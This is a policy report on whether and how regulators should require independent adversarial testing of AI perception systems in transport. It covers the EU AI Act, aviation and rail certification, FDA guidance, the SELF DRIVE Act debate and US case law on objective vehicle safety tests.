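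The provider also chooses the notified body and must declare that it has not made the same application to another. This stops the provider from applying to several bodies at once, but not from picking the most lenient. The amendments introduce codes for the kinds of AI that each body may assess, including one for systems that process images and video, but no code covers skill in attacking such systems.

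The amendments strengthen the assessment of Section A products in one respect, by adding a review of the provider's quality management, followed by periodic audits in which the notified body may carry out further tests. An audit two years after approval could include attacks that nobody knew about when the product was approved.

### Why Article 15 does not reach the shuttle directly

A train's safety component can count as high-risk under the AI Act, but trains are in Section B of Annex I, along with road vehicles, civil aviation and marine equipment. Only the Act's classification rule, an article on real-world testing and some closing provisions apply to Section B products, so Article 15 does not. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues' paper on AI in railways is right that many railway applications are high-risk under the Act, but misleading when it says that this imposes strict requirements.

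The closing provisions of the EU AI Act require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes detailed rules for each sector. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026. The amendments add the same duty to seven more articles of the main EU aviation regulation, to close gaps in the original text.

The AI Act's requirements for the system need only be "taken into account", not applied, so the Commission could consider adversarial inputs and decide that existing rules are good enough. The duty doesn't cover the Act's procedure for outside assessment, so each sector keeps its own. According to the preamble, sector laws are expected to incorporate the requirements "in due course", with no deadline for vehicles, aircraft or trains.

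The Commission changed its driverless-vehicle regulation in March 2026, a few months before the duty began. The next revision would be a good time to name altered road signs.

In the meantime, the amendments let member states allow real-world testing of Section B products to assess whether they meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. A member state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission, and the tests must also follow sector law. A government could use this to let a tester try adversarial signs on the shuttle, but it has no duty to do so, and the result would not replace type approval.

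### The 2026 amendments and their dates

The amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. This affects factory robots and could affect a driverless forklift in a bus depot. Industry groups had argued that sectors with their own product-safety laws should handle AI through those laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, but machinery has a stronger safeguard than the other Section B products. The Commission must adopt machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. These rules must also cover quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. There is therefore a deadline for protecting a forklift at the depot against adversarial inputs, but none for the passenger shuttle.

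The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for the uses in Annex III, such as traffic management |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for products under Annex I, including Article 15 for those in Section A |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply, even if they were on the market earlier |

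A provider that has sold at least one unit of a system before the requirements apply can usually keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A traffic-light system launched in November 2027 could therefore go on sale without meeting Article 15, and a city might use it without the provider having to comply until August 2030.

The delay happened mainly because standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities and assessment bodies. Niestadt reports a Commission estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, and NGOs disputed the need for the delay. If the standards bodies use the time to write a test method for adversarial robustness, the delay is easier to defend for that requirement than for most others, because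 an assessor without an agreed method might approve almost anything.

### How aviation certifies software

Suppose an aircraft has a camera system that finds the runway to help the crew land. With conventional software, engineers start with a requirement for the whole system, such as detecting the runway from three kilometres away in daylight. They break it into smaller requirements: finding straight edges, comparing them with the expected shape of a runway, and rejecting shapes with the wrong proportions. Programmers then write code for each small requirement. An inspector can trace every piece of code to the requirement it serves, and every requirement to a test.

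This tracing helps to catch behaviour that nobody asked for. If some code serves no requirement, the inspector asks why it is there. Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, since untested code could behave unexpectedly.

A neural network breaks this chain because engineers can't match its millions of parameters to smaller requirements, although they can still test whether it finds the runway from three kilometres away. Measuring how much code has run doesn't help either, because the network does nearly the same arithmetic on every picture, and a single photograph can run almost all the code. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that makes the same point about code coverage.

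Tracing was meant to expose behaviour that no requirement calls for, such as an adversarial weakness that makes a network ignore a runway with a certain pattern beside it. But no identifiable piece of code causes this weakness, so an inspector has nothing to question. Exact verification could fill part of this gap for the collision-avoidance networks described earlier, but those had five inputs each and a camera has millions.

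### EASA's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agrees that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down through a system. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September that it instead wants evidence about how the developer built the model as well as about the finished product. This includes how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the data represent real operations, how the model performs in unusual conditions, and how the developer controls later versions.

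How much evidence the rules require depends on how much people rely on the AI. If someone independently checks all of an AI tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. This is sensible for ordinary errors, but for attacks it also matters whether the same input can fool the check. A second camera system looking at the same pattern could make the same mistake, while a radio landing aid would not.

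In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first set of draft specifications that it presents as its response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviation has therefore gone further than most transport sectors in adapting those requirements to its own field. The draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA would at first limit how critical the AI's function may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. That ban would at least ensure that the model in the aircraft is the one the tester examined.

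The draft is not yet law. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from September 2026, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also consulted until 12 August on technical guidance for "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. These systems most resemble a driverless shuttle, because no pilot is there to notice a camera error.

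EASA's September paper includes robustness testing in its list of evidence and warns that AI may be sensitive to cyber threats, but it doesn't mention adversarial inputs by name. It suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and "what may need independent assessment", but leaves the answer to each authority.

Aviation may have the same gap between safety and security as the car industry. EASA's 2024 guidance has separate parts on the safety assessment of machine learning and on information security. Its existing security rules for large aircraft protect against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". That phrase clearly covers a hacker who sends commands to an aircraft's network, but someone who paints a pattern beside a runway does not interact with the aircraft electronically. EASA could close the gap during its AI rulemaking, because the plan also covers aviation's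 information-security regulation.

### The FAA and the industry standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and proposes starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience. It sets out principles and plans, so it does not require applicants to run adversarial tests.

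The FAA intends to rely partly on industry standards. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working on a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that describes a development process for aviation products containing machine learning. The committee planned to limit the first edition to models trained on labelled examples before entering service. A process standard can make developers define what inputs a model should handle and keep evidence that it handles them, but like accreditation, it can't replace testing by a skilled attacker.

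### Railways keep AI out of safety-critical work

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, report that strict standards currently limit AI in rail to uses that are not safety-critical, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Trains may not rely on a neural network to read signals or detect obstacles on the track.

The standards assign each function one of four safety integrity levels according to how often it may fail dangerously. On the Copenhagen Metro, the systems that set routes and control train speed are at the highest level, and the doors are one level lower. Both levels permit only failure rates that are far too low to demonstrate by testing a camera system.

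Lefebvre Renard and colleagues use an attack on a signal classifier to show why adversarial examples make approval harder. As a first step, they propose checking that any alteration that fools the model is large enough for a person to notice or to make the mistake understandable. This would rule out the most embarrassing failures, but it is a weak standard for safety. Stickers on a stop sign can fool a model even though people see them and still read the sign correctly. A driverless train may also have nobody on board to notice the alteration.

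Their stronger proposal is to use networks with a built-in limit on how fast the output can change, called Lipschitz networks. Suppose such a network gives "stop" the score *s*<sub>1</sub> and "proceed" the lower score *s*<sub>2</sub>, and that an alteration of a given size can change either score by at most *K* times that size. To make "proceed" win, the attacker has to close the gap from both sides, so no alteration smaller than

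$$r=\frac{s_1-s_2}{2K}$$

can change the answer. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.2 and *K* is 1, *r* is 0.3. The train can calculate this certificate from one pass through the network, whereas randomized smoothing needs many noisy copies of each picture. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest that when the certified limit is too low, the system should switch to a slower method or hand over to a person.

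This design is promising for trains, which can often stop safely when the network is uncertain. However, the certificate has the same limits as the smoothing described earlier. Most stickers exceed the certified size, and the method can also certify a wrong answer. If the attacker's pattern has already made the network output "proceed" with high confidence, the fallback will not start.

Railways have a tradition of outside assessment. For significant changes, EU law requires an independent assessment body to examine how the railway company has managed the risks, although the company often appoints that body. A railway that wanted to use AI to read signals would therefore already have an assessor who could ask about attacks. But the assessor would have no agreed way to judge the answer, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that current standards do not fully address AI.

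The ban would not work for road vehicles, which have to read signs because roads have no equivalent of a railway's central signalling system. It restricts trains much less, since conventional equipment already does the safety-critical work.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they are sold. Its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued in 2023 and revised in 2025, asks manufacturers to submit the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the device. The test report should describe the testers' independence and technical expertise, and the test's scope, length, methods and findings.

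The FDA asks how independent the testers were from the engineers who designed the device, and notes that a third party may sometimes be necessary. A manufacturer that uses a third party should submit the tester's original report. This prevents the manufacturer from submitting only a favourable summary, and would make it harder to hide an inconvenient result, as Boeing did with its simulator test.

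A penetration test can easily miss adversarial inputs. A tester might show that nobody can break into a hospital scanner's network connection but not check whether an altered image fools the AI that looks for tumours. But the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists such attacks, which it calls model evasion, among the threats that manufacturers should consider. An FDA reviewer who applied both documents could reasonably ask who had tested for evasion and how independent the testers were.

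The guidance formally consists of recommendations, but since 2023 US law has required manufacturers of connected devices to show reasonable assurance of cybersecurity in their applications. A manufacturer that ignores the guidance therefore needs another convincing way to show that assurance.

Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I to the EU AI Act, so Article 15 will apply to them directly from 2 August 2028. A device's AI counts as high-risk only if the device needs a third-party assessment. Most devices with high-risk AI will therefore go to a notified body that can demand adversarial tests.

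### Defence and government use

The US Department of Defense wrote its 2025 guidebook for government test teams, who work for the buyer. These second-party testers do not depend on the developer for income, but they may feel pressure from a department that wants the system quickly. Unlike most regulators, the buyer can require access to the model in the purchase contract.

The guidebook recommends involving testers from the beginning of development. They can then make sure that requirements are testable and learn how the system works, which would help them attack it later. But a tester who has helped shape a design for two years may be reluctant to report that it fails. To avoid this, the shuttle's city could have one team advise during development and another run the final attacks.

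The department also recommends supplementing physical tests with mathematical methods, and warns that frequent changes to a system make it hard to generalise from any one test. Its guidebook does not set a minimum level of adversarial robustness.

Statement 28 of Australia's technical standard for AI in government requires agencies to test a system's speed and capacity, its safety measures, and its reliability under stress and extreme conditions. It recommends but does not require adversarial testing, which includes attacks through altered inputs. The mandatory safety tests do include "incorrect or harmful inputs". A cautious agency could read this phrase to cover stickers on signs, but an agency short of money could test only a few corrupted files.

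A recommendation seems too weak for a system that could kill someone, though it is understandable in a standard for all of government, since a team building a letter-sorting tool doesn't need a specialist to attack it. *Statement 28* also doesn't specify who should run the adversarial tests, so the developer's own staff could do them.

### Which rules come closest

| Rules | Does anyone have to consider adversarial inputs? | Who tests or assesses? | Status in December 2026 |
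|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, medical devices | Yes, "where appropriate" | The provider tests, and a notified body reviews and can run its own tests | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, traffic management | Yes, "where appropriate" | The provider alone | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EASA's AI specifications | EASA asks for robustness testing and attention to cyber threats | EASA leaves open what needs independent assessment | Draft |
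| European rail | No AI-specific rule | An independent body assesses significant changes | In force, with AI kept out of safety-critical work |
| FDA guidance | The draft AI guidance recommends it | The manufacturer or a third party, with the testers' independence disclosed | Cybersecurity guidance in use |
| US defence guidebook | It sets no required level of robustness | Government test teams | Guidance |
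| Australia's *Statement 28* | Recommended | Not specified | In use |

FDA practice today comes closest to requiring independent adversarial testing of AI. The FDA reviews the evidence before a product is sold, expects testing by people who try to break the product, and asks how independent those testers were. The main weakness is that the adversarial testing depends on draft guidance and on how much the reviewer knows about AI.

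The AI Act should go further for medical devices from August 2028, because it is binding law that explicitly covers adversarial inputs and lets an outside body, called a notified body, run its own tests. How often notified bodies do so will depend on whether their staff can tell from a provider's documents that its search for adversarial inputs was weak.

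## When should an agency require independent testing before deployment?

An agency that can require adversarial testing still has to decide which systems need it. Few people can attack an AI system well, and testing harmless systems leaves them less time for dangerous ones. If a rule covered all AI in transport, they would have so many systems to test that most of the tests would be shallow.

### Six conditions

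*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) defines risk as a combination of how likely a hazardous event is and how severe its outcome would be. The paper, which the US Department of Transportation produced with NASA, covers AI risks in general. For adversarial inputs, an agency can break this definition into six conditions.

An agency should first consider how severe the harm could be. If the worst result of a wrong output is a late delivery, the agency has little reason to pay specialists to attack the system. But even a system that could kill someone may not need adversarial testing if outsiders can't reach its inputs. For example, a camera in a locked tunnel is harder to fool than one on a public road, where anyone can put up a poster.

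It also matters whether a whole fleet shares the same flaw. A drunk driver endangers the people near one vehicle, but if 5,000 trucks run the same sign detector, a pattern that fools one will probably fool the others, and an attacker can print as many copies as they like. Shared software also makes testing cheaper per truck, because one test covers the whole fleet. A $1.5 million test costs $300 per truck for a fleet of 5,000, but $300,000 per truck for a fleet of five.

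The fourth condition is that no human or second sensor can catch the error. Yu and colleagues note that human operators have traditionally been central to dealing with hazards, and that fully automated systems usually handle unexpected circumstances less well. A second sensor can catch some of the errors a driver would, provided the same input doesn't fool both sensors, so a map that shows the stop sign protects against a sticker better than a second camera does.

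An agency should require independent testing before deployment when a system's errors could cause harm that can't be undone, such as a fatal crash. It can let a company release a scheduling system, monitor it and fix problems as they appear, because a dispatcher can correct a bad schedule the same afternoon.

Finally, requiring a test makes sense only if a valid one exists. If nobody knows how to attack a kind of system competently, a compulsory test will produce reassuring reports based on little evidence. In that case, the agency would do better to restrict the system's role, as European railways do by keeping AI out of safety-critical work.

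An agency has little reason to require an adversarial test if a wrong output can do almost no harm or if outsiders have no way to reach the inputs, even when the system meets all the other conditions. The agency therefore shouldn't just count how many of these conditions a system meets.

### Three systems compared

The table applies the conditions to a tool that schedules freight, a driver aid that reads road signs, and a truck that drives on public motorways with nobody on board.

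| Condition | Freight scheduling tool | Sign-reading driver aid | Driverless truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Late deliveries and wasted fuel | A wrong symbol, or sudden braking if the aid controls the car | Deaths |
| Access to inputs | Staff and customers with accounts | Anyone beside the road | Anyone beside the road |
| Shared flaw | One company's schedules | Every car with the same software | Every truck with the same software |
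| Human or second sensor | A dispatcher | A driver, if attentive | Other sensors and a map |
| Reversible harm | Usually, within hours | Yes, if the aid only displays the sign | No |
| Valid test | Ordinary data checks suit it better | Yes | Yes, though track runs are expensive |
| Independent adversarial test before deployment? | No | Only if the aid brakes or steers | Yes |

Transport companies already use AI for scheduling. *Summary of RFI Responses* (Atkinson, Choi and colleagues, 2024) includes airline timetables, rail and public transport among its examples. An attacker could enter false orders into a freight scheduler to send trucks to empty warehouses. The dispatcher would soon hear about it, and simple checks, such as phoning a new customer before sending 40 trucks, would prevent most of the damage.

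The harm could be larger if one tool scheduled much of a country's food supply. Abbott (2026) points out in *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify* that disabling part of the US truck fleet could seriously disrupt the economy. But an attacker with that aim would more likely break into the company's computers than search for an order that confuses the model. The agency should therefore ask for ordinary security and a way to schedule by hand. The answer would change if the tool also decided how long drivers may work without rest, because its errors could then cause crashes.

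The driver aid is much easier to attack. Ma and colleagues made false signs appear on the dashboards of two production cars in 97% of runs, using posters that anyone could put up. If the aid only displays the sign, the driver can ignore it, and an agency has no strong reason to delay sales. The agency could instead buy a few cars, test them and publish the results, which would put pressure on manufacturers.

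When an aid brakes for a sign, however, the driver may have less than a second to overrule it, and the car behind may have no warning. Yu and colleagues also warn that systems in which people and automation share control create hazards beyond those of either alone. A driver who trusts the aid will be slower to notice that it is wrong.

The driverless truck meets nearly all the conditions, although its other sensors and map may catch some errors. It can weigh 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes), nobody on board can take over, and anyone on a public road can put things in view of its cameras. If the same truck moved containers inside a fenced port, outsiders would have little access to its inputs and the port could keep people out of its way, so an agency could reasonably require less.

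### What a test has to be worth

A requirement is worthwhile if the expected loss that it prevents exceeds what it costs:

$$p \times L \times s \;>\; C_{\text{test}} + C_{\text{delay}}$$

*p* is the probability of a harmful attack in a given year, *L* is the loss the attack would cause, and *s* is the share of that loss the test would prevent. The right-hand side is the cost of the test plus the cost of any delay. Each condition affects one of these numbers. Severe or irreversible harm and a shared flaw raise *L*, easy access raises *p*, and a good backstop lowers *L*. If no valid test exists, *s* is close to zero.

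In a hypothetical example, a successful attack on a fleet of driverless trucks would cost $200 million, counting deaths, injuries and the grounding of the fleet. An independent test would prevent 40% of that loss on average, because it has an 80% chance of finding the weakness and the repair would then halve the loss. The test costs $1.5 million and causes no delay.

The test is worth its cost if the yearly probability of an attack is above about 1.9%. At 1%, the expected benefit is 0.01 × $200 million × 0.4, or $0.8 million, which is less than the test costs. At 5%, the benefit is $4 million, well above the cost.

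An agency can estimate most of these numbers. Testers will quote a price, insurers have data on what crashes cost, and trials with planted flaws would give a rough idea of how many weaknesses a tester finds. But the decision also depends on how often people will attack driverless trucks, and nobody has good data on that.

A clean record gives the agency only limited help in estimating the risk of a harmful attack. If ten similar fleets had each run for five years without one, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the yearly probability at about 6% per fleet, so the true figure could still be 1% or 5%. To get the limit below 1.9%, the agency would need about 160 fleet-years without a harmful attack. It would also have to assume that attackers will behave in future as they did in the past.

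The threshold also depends on the cost of delay and how long the result stays valid. If delay costs another $1 million, the test breaks even only at a probability of 3.1%. If the result stays valid for two years, the benefit doubles and a 1% probability is just enough to justify the test. But if the developer retrains the detector after three months and the old result no longer applies, the test loses most of its benefit and would save only about $1 million at a 5% probability.

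Because the probability is so uncertain, an agency can start from the break-even point of 1.9% a year and ask whether a higher probability is believable. That figure may seem high for a few trucks on a quiet route, but it is easy to believe for thousands of trucks that people blame for lost jobs.

### The dispute over unverified safety cases

In the United States, the argument is mostly about whether anyone outside the manufacturer should check its safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill, would require a manufacturer to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system, but to submit it to the transport department only "upon request", as Abbott reports. A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. Debbie Dingell withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

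Brooks (2026), who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told the subcommittee that such a safety case amounts to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". Consumer Reports (2026), which tests products, also objects to companies that "grade their own homework". It wants independent verification of safety claims and would allow confidentiality only for true trade secrets.

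Truckers have made the most specific complaint. OOIDA's *Opposition to H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a letter from an association of small trucking businesses and drivers, objects that the bill would put 80,000-pound trucks on the road based on companies' "unverified assertions". The association cites as a precedent electronic logging devices, which record a truck's location and running time. Federal rules require these devices but let manufacturers certify their own products without outside testing. Researchers later reported weaknesses in the devices that could let malicious software spread from truck to truck.

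That is a good example of a flaw that a whole fleet shares, although it involves breaking into a device rather than fooling a camera. The association's members stand to lose work to driverless trucks, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them.

A trucker quoted in Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* compares self-certification to the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The comparison is slightly off, because the Federal Aviation Administration did have to approve that aircraft, and the problem was who did the checking.

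Consumer Reports and the truckers' association want outside verification, but they do not specifically ask for adversarial tests, so it might not include altered signs. Consumer Reports cites its December 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, in which 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for autonomous vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it. The respondents probably had pedestrians and bad weather in mind, but a sticker or a fake sign would fit naturally into such a test.

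On the other side, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers that sell in the United States, supports safety cases but opposes "pre-deployment gatekeeping". In its comments on the UN's draft rules for automated driving, it argues that:

- no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft expects;
- the draft sets no deadline for a decision and no way to appeal, so reviews could hold up technology that saves lives;
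- a shortage of qualified reviewers could delay releases further;
- each outside reviewer is another point at which trade secrets could leak;
- lawyers could use the documents against manufacturers in court.

It would accept reviewers from inside the company if they were separate enough from the developers. It would also have the federal regulator audit documents and concentrate on monitoring vehicles after release.

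The concern about capacity is partly right, because few testers can attack a perception system well. The same association raised this concern in 2025 against a proposed federal programme. In its 2024 comments on California's draft rules, it doubted that the state could assess safety cases without more expert staff.

A shortage of experts is as much a reason to train and hire more as to forgo independent testing. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino and colleagues, 2024) notes that independent bodies already evaluate safety cases in the nuclear and maritime industries. Auditing documents also takes expertise, because the auditor has to recognise a weak search for failures.

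A developer has a reason not to look for weaknesses if the test report could be used in a lawsuit, but keeping such reports out of court deprives injured people of some of their best evidence. Compulsory testing avoids part of this problem because the developer can no longer choose not to look.

The bill also has supporters outside the car industry. United for Autonomy (2026), a coalition that includes organisations of blind and disabled people as well as industry groups, welcomed the draft because autonomous vehicles could give millions of Americans better access to transport. A delay disadvantages people who can't drive, even if nobody is hurt.

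The US transport department heard from many of these groups in 2024, when it asked for views on AI in transport. It received 112 responses. Atkinson and colleagues counted 95 as responsive, most from industry. Most respondents mentioned cybersecurity as a challenge, and many raised AI assurance, or ways to evaluate whether an AI system has the properties it should. The Florida Center for Cybersecurity called for a programme to audit AI models. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, was confident that developers can reduce the risks and asked for federal money to make the supply chain more secure, but did not discuss outside testing.

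The responses show that concern about security extends well beyond safety campaigners, but not how many respondents would support a compulsory test. People who answer a government inquiry are also not a random sample of any wider group.

### Three objections to a requirement

The public record contains no crash caused by an adversarial pattern. This is a good reason not to test everything, and it counts against very high estimates of the probability of attack. It is weaker evidence about large fleets, which have barely begun to operate. According to Farrah (2026), who heads the developers' association, its members' vehicles had driven 145 million autonomous miles on US roads by May 2025. Even if none of those miles included a harmful attack, the rate could still be as high as one per 48 million miles under the 3/*n* rule, and a large trucking fleet could drive that far in a year.

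Waiting for a crash also means the rules will address a failure that has already happened. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government is responding to mishaps on the road by developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. Such requirements are useful, but they are unlikely to cover an attack that nobody has yet recognised as one.

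Another objection is that a vandal with a spanner can remove the stop sign, which takes no knowledge of AI and endangers human drivers too. This is a strong point about attacks that hide a sign. Testers could run an inexpensive test for these attacks by removing the sign and seeing whether the vehicle stops because of its map. A vehicle that passes will probably also stop when a sticker hides the sign, as long as the map is up to date.

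The objection is weaker for fake signs. If a vandal stole a real sign and put it up elsewhere, other drivers would see it and someone would probably report it. A poster that looks like street art to people, but that one company's trucks classify as a speed limit sign, could stay up for weeks. The attacker can also choose which company to target, which matters if the aim is extortion.

The most serious objection to requiring testing before deployment is that delay leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled US road deaths under different release policies. One policy allowed automated vehicles on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting never led to fewer deaths under any conditions they explored, and in some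 cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The policies led to similar numbers of deaths only if the vehicles improved quickly without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

Later crash data support this argument in one way and weaken it in another. Farrah reports 0.87 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, against 8.04 for human drivers, a reduction of 89%. If that is right, each month without such vehicles leads to more preventable injury crashes than it would if they were only 10% safer. But Waymo achieved this with a fairly small fleet, so rapid improvement without widespread deployment now looks less implausible. The figures come from an industry association whose members include Waymo. They cover taxis on city streets up to June 2025 and may not hold for trucks on motorways.

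RAND's model also compares policies whose effects build up over decades, whereas an adversarial test should take weeks or months. Even a month's delay would mean about three more injury crashes if a new taxi fleet would have driven 400,000 miles in that time with Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. The agency can avoid much of the delay by having the test run alongside the developer's own final checks. Delay is therefore a strong argument against a review with no deadline, but a fairly weak one against a short test that starts early.

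A low crash rate in ordinary traffic is also weak evidence of how a vehicle will behave when someone attacks it. A fleet could be 89% safer than human drivers on average and still brake unnecessarily wherever an attacker puts up a copy of the same poster.

### Alternatives to a mandate

An agency could use other measures to replace independent testing or reduce how much it needs. Process audits are the easiest of these to apply to many companies at once. An auditor can find out whether a company looked for adversarial weaknesses, who did the work and what happened to the findings. An audit would catch a developer that never thought about altered signs, but not one that searched poorly for weaknesses and kept good records.

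Unlike testing, redundancy reduces the harm from attacks nobody has thought of. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from a truck's camera on 30% of approaches, and the truck's map lacks the sign on 2% of them. If the two failures are independent, the truck misses the sign on only 0.6% of approaches. But the map offers less protection against fake signs, because a real temporary sign may be missing from it too, and an attacker may look for places where the map is wrong.

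In a bug bounty, a company pays outside researchers for each weakness they report. This rewards them for finding faults that an auditor hired by the developer may have a financial reason to overlook. A bounty can also give researchers legal permission to test. But few researchers can afford a truck and a closed track in the hope of a reward, and most bounties cover products already in use. If nobody claims the money, the agency can't tell whether the system is robust or the reward was too small.

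Liability would lead a developer to buy every test worth its price if the developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, but a company can lose only what it has. With the invented figures above and a 5% chance of attack, the test is worth $4 million to the public. It would save a start-up with $50 million in assets and no insurance only $1 million, so the start-up would not spend $1.5 million on it. Victims would also struggle to prove that a sticker caused the crash, and Brooks warns that passengers may have signed away their right to sue by agreeing to private arbitration.

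Monitoring after release detects some attacks better than others. D'Agostino and colleagues distinguish injuries and deaths from earlier warning signs, such as hard braking and near misses. If 30 trucks brake sharply at the same spot on an empty road, someone should check there for a poster. But if a truck drives past a hidden stop sign without hitting anything, there may be no such warning.

Good monitoring also needs data that companies don't always want to provide. Carmakers prefer monitoring to review before release, yet the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) called the quarterly reports in a proposed federal programme burdensome. It also opposed a separate duty to report cyber incidents, arguing that existing rules already cover incidents that threaten safety.

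These measures can make a full adversarial test unnecessary. If redundancy cut the loss in the invented example from $200 million to $20 million, the test would be worth only $0.4 million a year, even at a 5% probability of attack. An agency can use the lower loss figure only if someone independent has checked that the redundancy works, for instance by removing the sign from the detector's output and seeing whether the truck still stops.

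## How can a requirement be written into law and kept current?

If an agency decides that driverless trucks need an independent adversarial test, its lawyers will want one that gives the same result whoever runs it, because a manufacturer can't plan for a test whose outcome depends on the tester. But a skilled attacker studies a particular system and designs patterns to fool it, so a good adversarial test differs from system to system and gets harder as attack methods improve.

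A city can avoid much of this problem by writing the test into its contract to buy a shuttle. U.S. federal regulators can't, because manufacturers can ask a court to strike down a vehicle standard if its test is not objective.

### What counts as an objective test

The US statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Standards*, requires every vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a safety need and "be stated in objective terms". Federal appeals courts interpreted this language in the 1970s.

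The leading case is the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), in which carmakers challenged a standard that in practice required airbags. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, planned to check compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside. Its specifications allowed a dummy's neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The court ruled that a test is objective only if it gives identical results under identical conditions and compliance depends on instrument readings, not opinion. It struck down the dummy specification and held that NHTSA may require carmakers to develop a new safety device, but not to develop the test for it at the same time.

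A rule that only told an expert to try to make the truck fail would not meet this definition, since two experts would design different stickers. But much of an adversarial test could meet it. Testers can measure whether a truck stopped before the line. If the rule fixes the software, the hardware and the random starting points, a computer search is close to repeatable and probably more consistent than a crash dummy was in 1971.

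In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, applied the same definition to a braking test for trucks. The test specified how much grip the road surface should have. The court found this objective but not practicable, because a surface's grip changes over time and manufacturers could be sure of passing only by testing on slicker roads than the rule described. NHTSA said it allowed for this by running its own tests on a grippier surface. The court held that informal assurances were not enough, and that manufacturers are entitled to criteria they can rely on "with certainty".

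The Ninth Circuit also struck down the rule's stopping distances from 60 mph because of their side effects. To meet them, manufacturers fitted stronger front brakes and antilock devices, and trucks could jackknife or pull to one side when the devices failed. One freight company found that 65% of the antilock devices it checked on its trailers were malfunctioning. An adversarial requirement could also have side effects, because image models trained to resist attacks tend to misread unaltered pictures more often. NHTSA would need evidence that trucks built to pass the test still read ordinary signs as well as before.

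Courts may be more lenient about a test that only informs buyers. In *B. F. Goodrich Company v. Department of Transportation* (1976), the Sixth Circuit accepted "reasonably fair and reasonably reliable" procedures for grading tyres because a low grade could not keep a tyre off the market. The road used for the wear test changed with weather and use, so testers were to drive reference tyres in the same convoy as the tyres they were grading and use them to correct for those changes. An adversarial laboratory could similarly test detectors with planted flaws to check whether its search was weaker than usual.

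"Practicable" also covers cost. Jones (1988), writing as NHTSA's chief counsel, summarised the case law in *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act*. NHTSA may require technology that does not exist yet, but it must study the economic effects and consider whether the public will accept the result. It could therefore require detectors to be more robust than today's, provided it had investigated whether manufacturers could achieve this and at what cost.

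### NHTSA's planned performance rule

In March 2026 NHTSA started work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency expects them to become one or more safety standards, which would have to satisfy the courts' tests. The rule's entry in the federal regulatory agenda, number 2127-AM99, describes "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of how well a system handles specific driving tasks, and does not mention attacks. It gives October 2026 as the date for an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before it proposes a text.

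According to TTNews' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies, and aims to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's current term ends. Manufacturers can have that certainty if a rule specifies one sticker, but not if it covers stickers in general.

### Three forms of rule

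The agency could publish a fixed set of attacks, such as 50 printed patterns with exact positions, speeds and lighting. This is the easiest form to defend in court, and any laboratory could run it. But a developer could train its truck to resist those 50 patterns and no others. The set would also become outdated, and NHTSA can be slow to revise its rules. In 1966 Congress told the government to produce the tyre grades within two years, but NHTSA did not issue them until 1975. A published set would still be a cheap way to check that a developer has not ignored the problem altogether.

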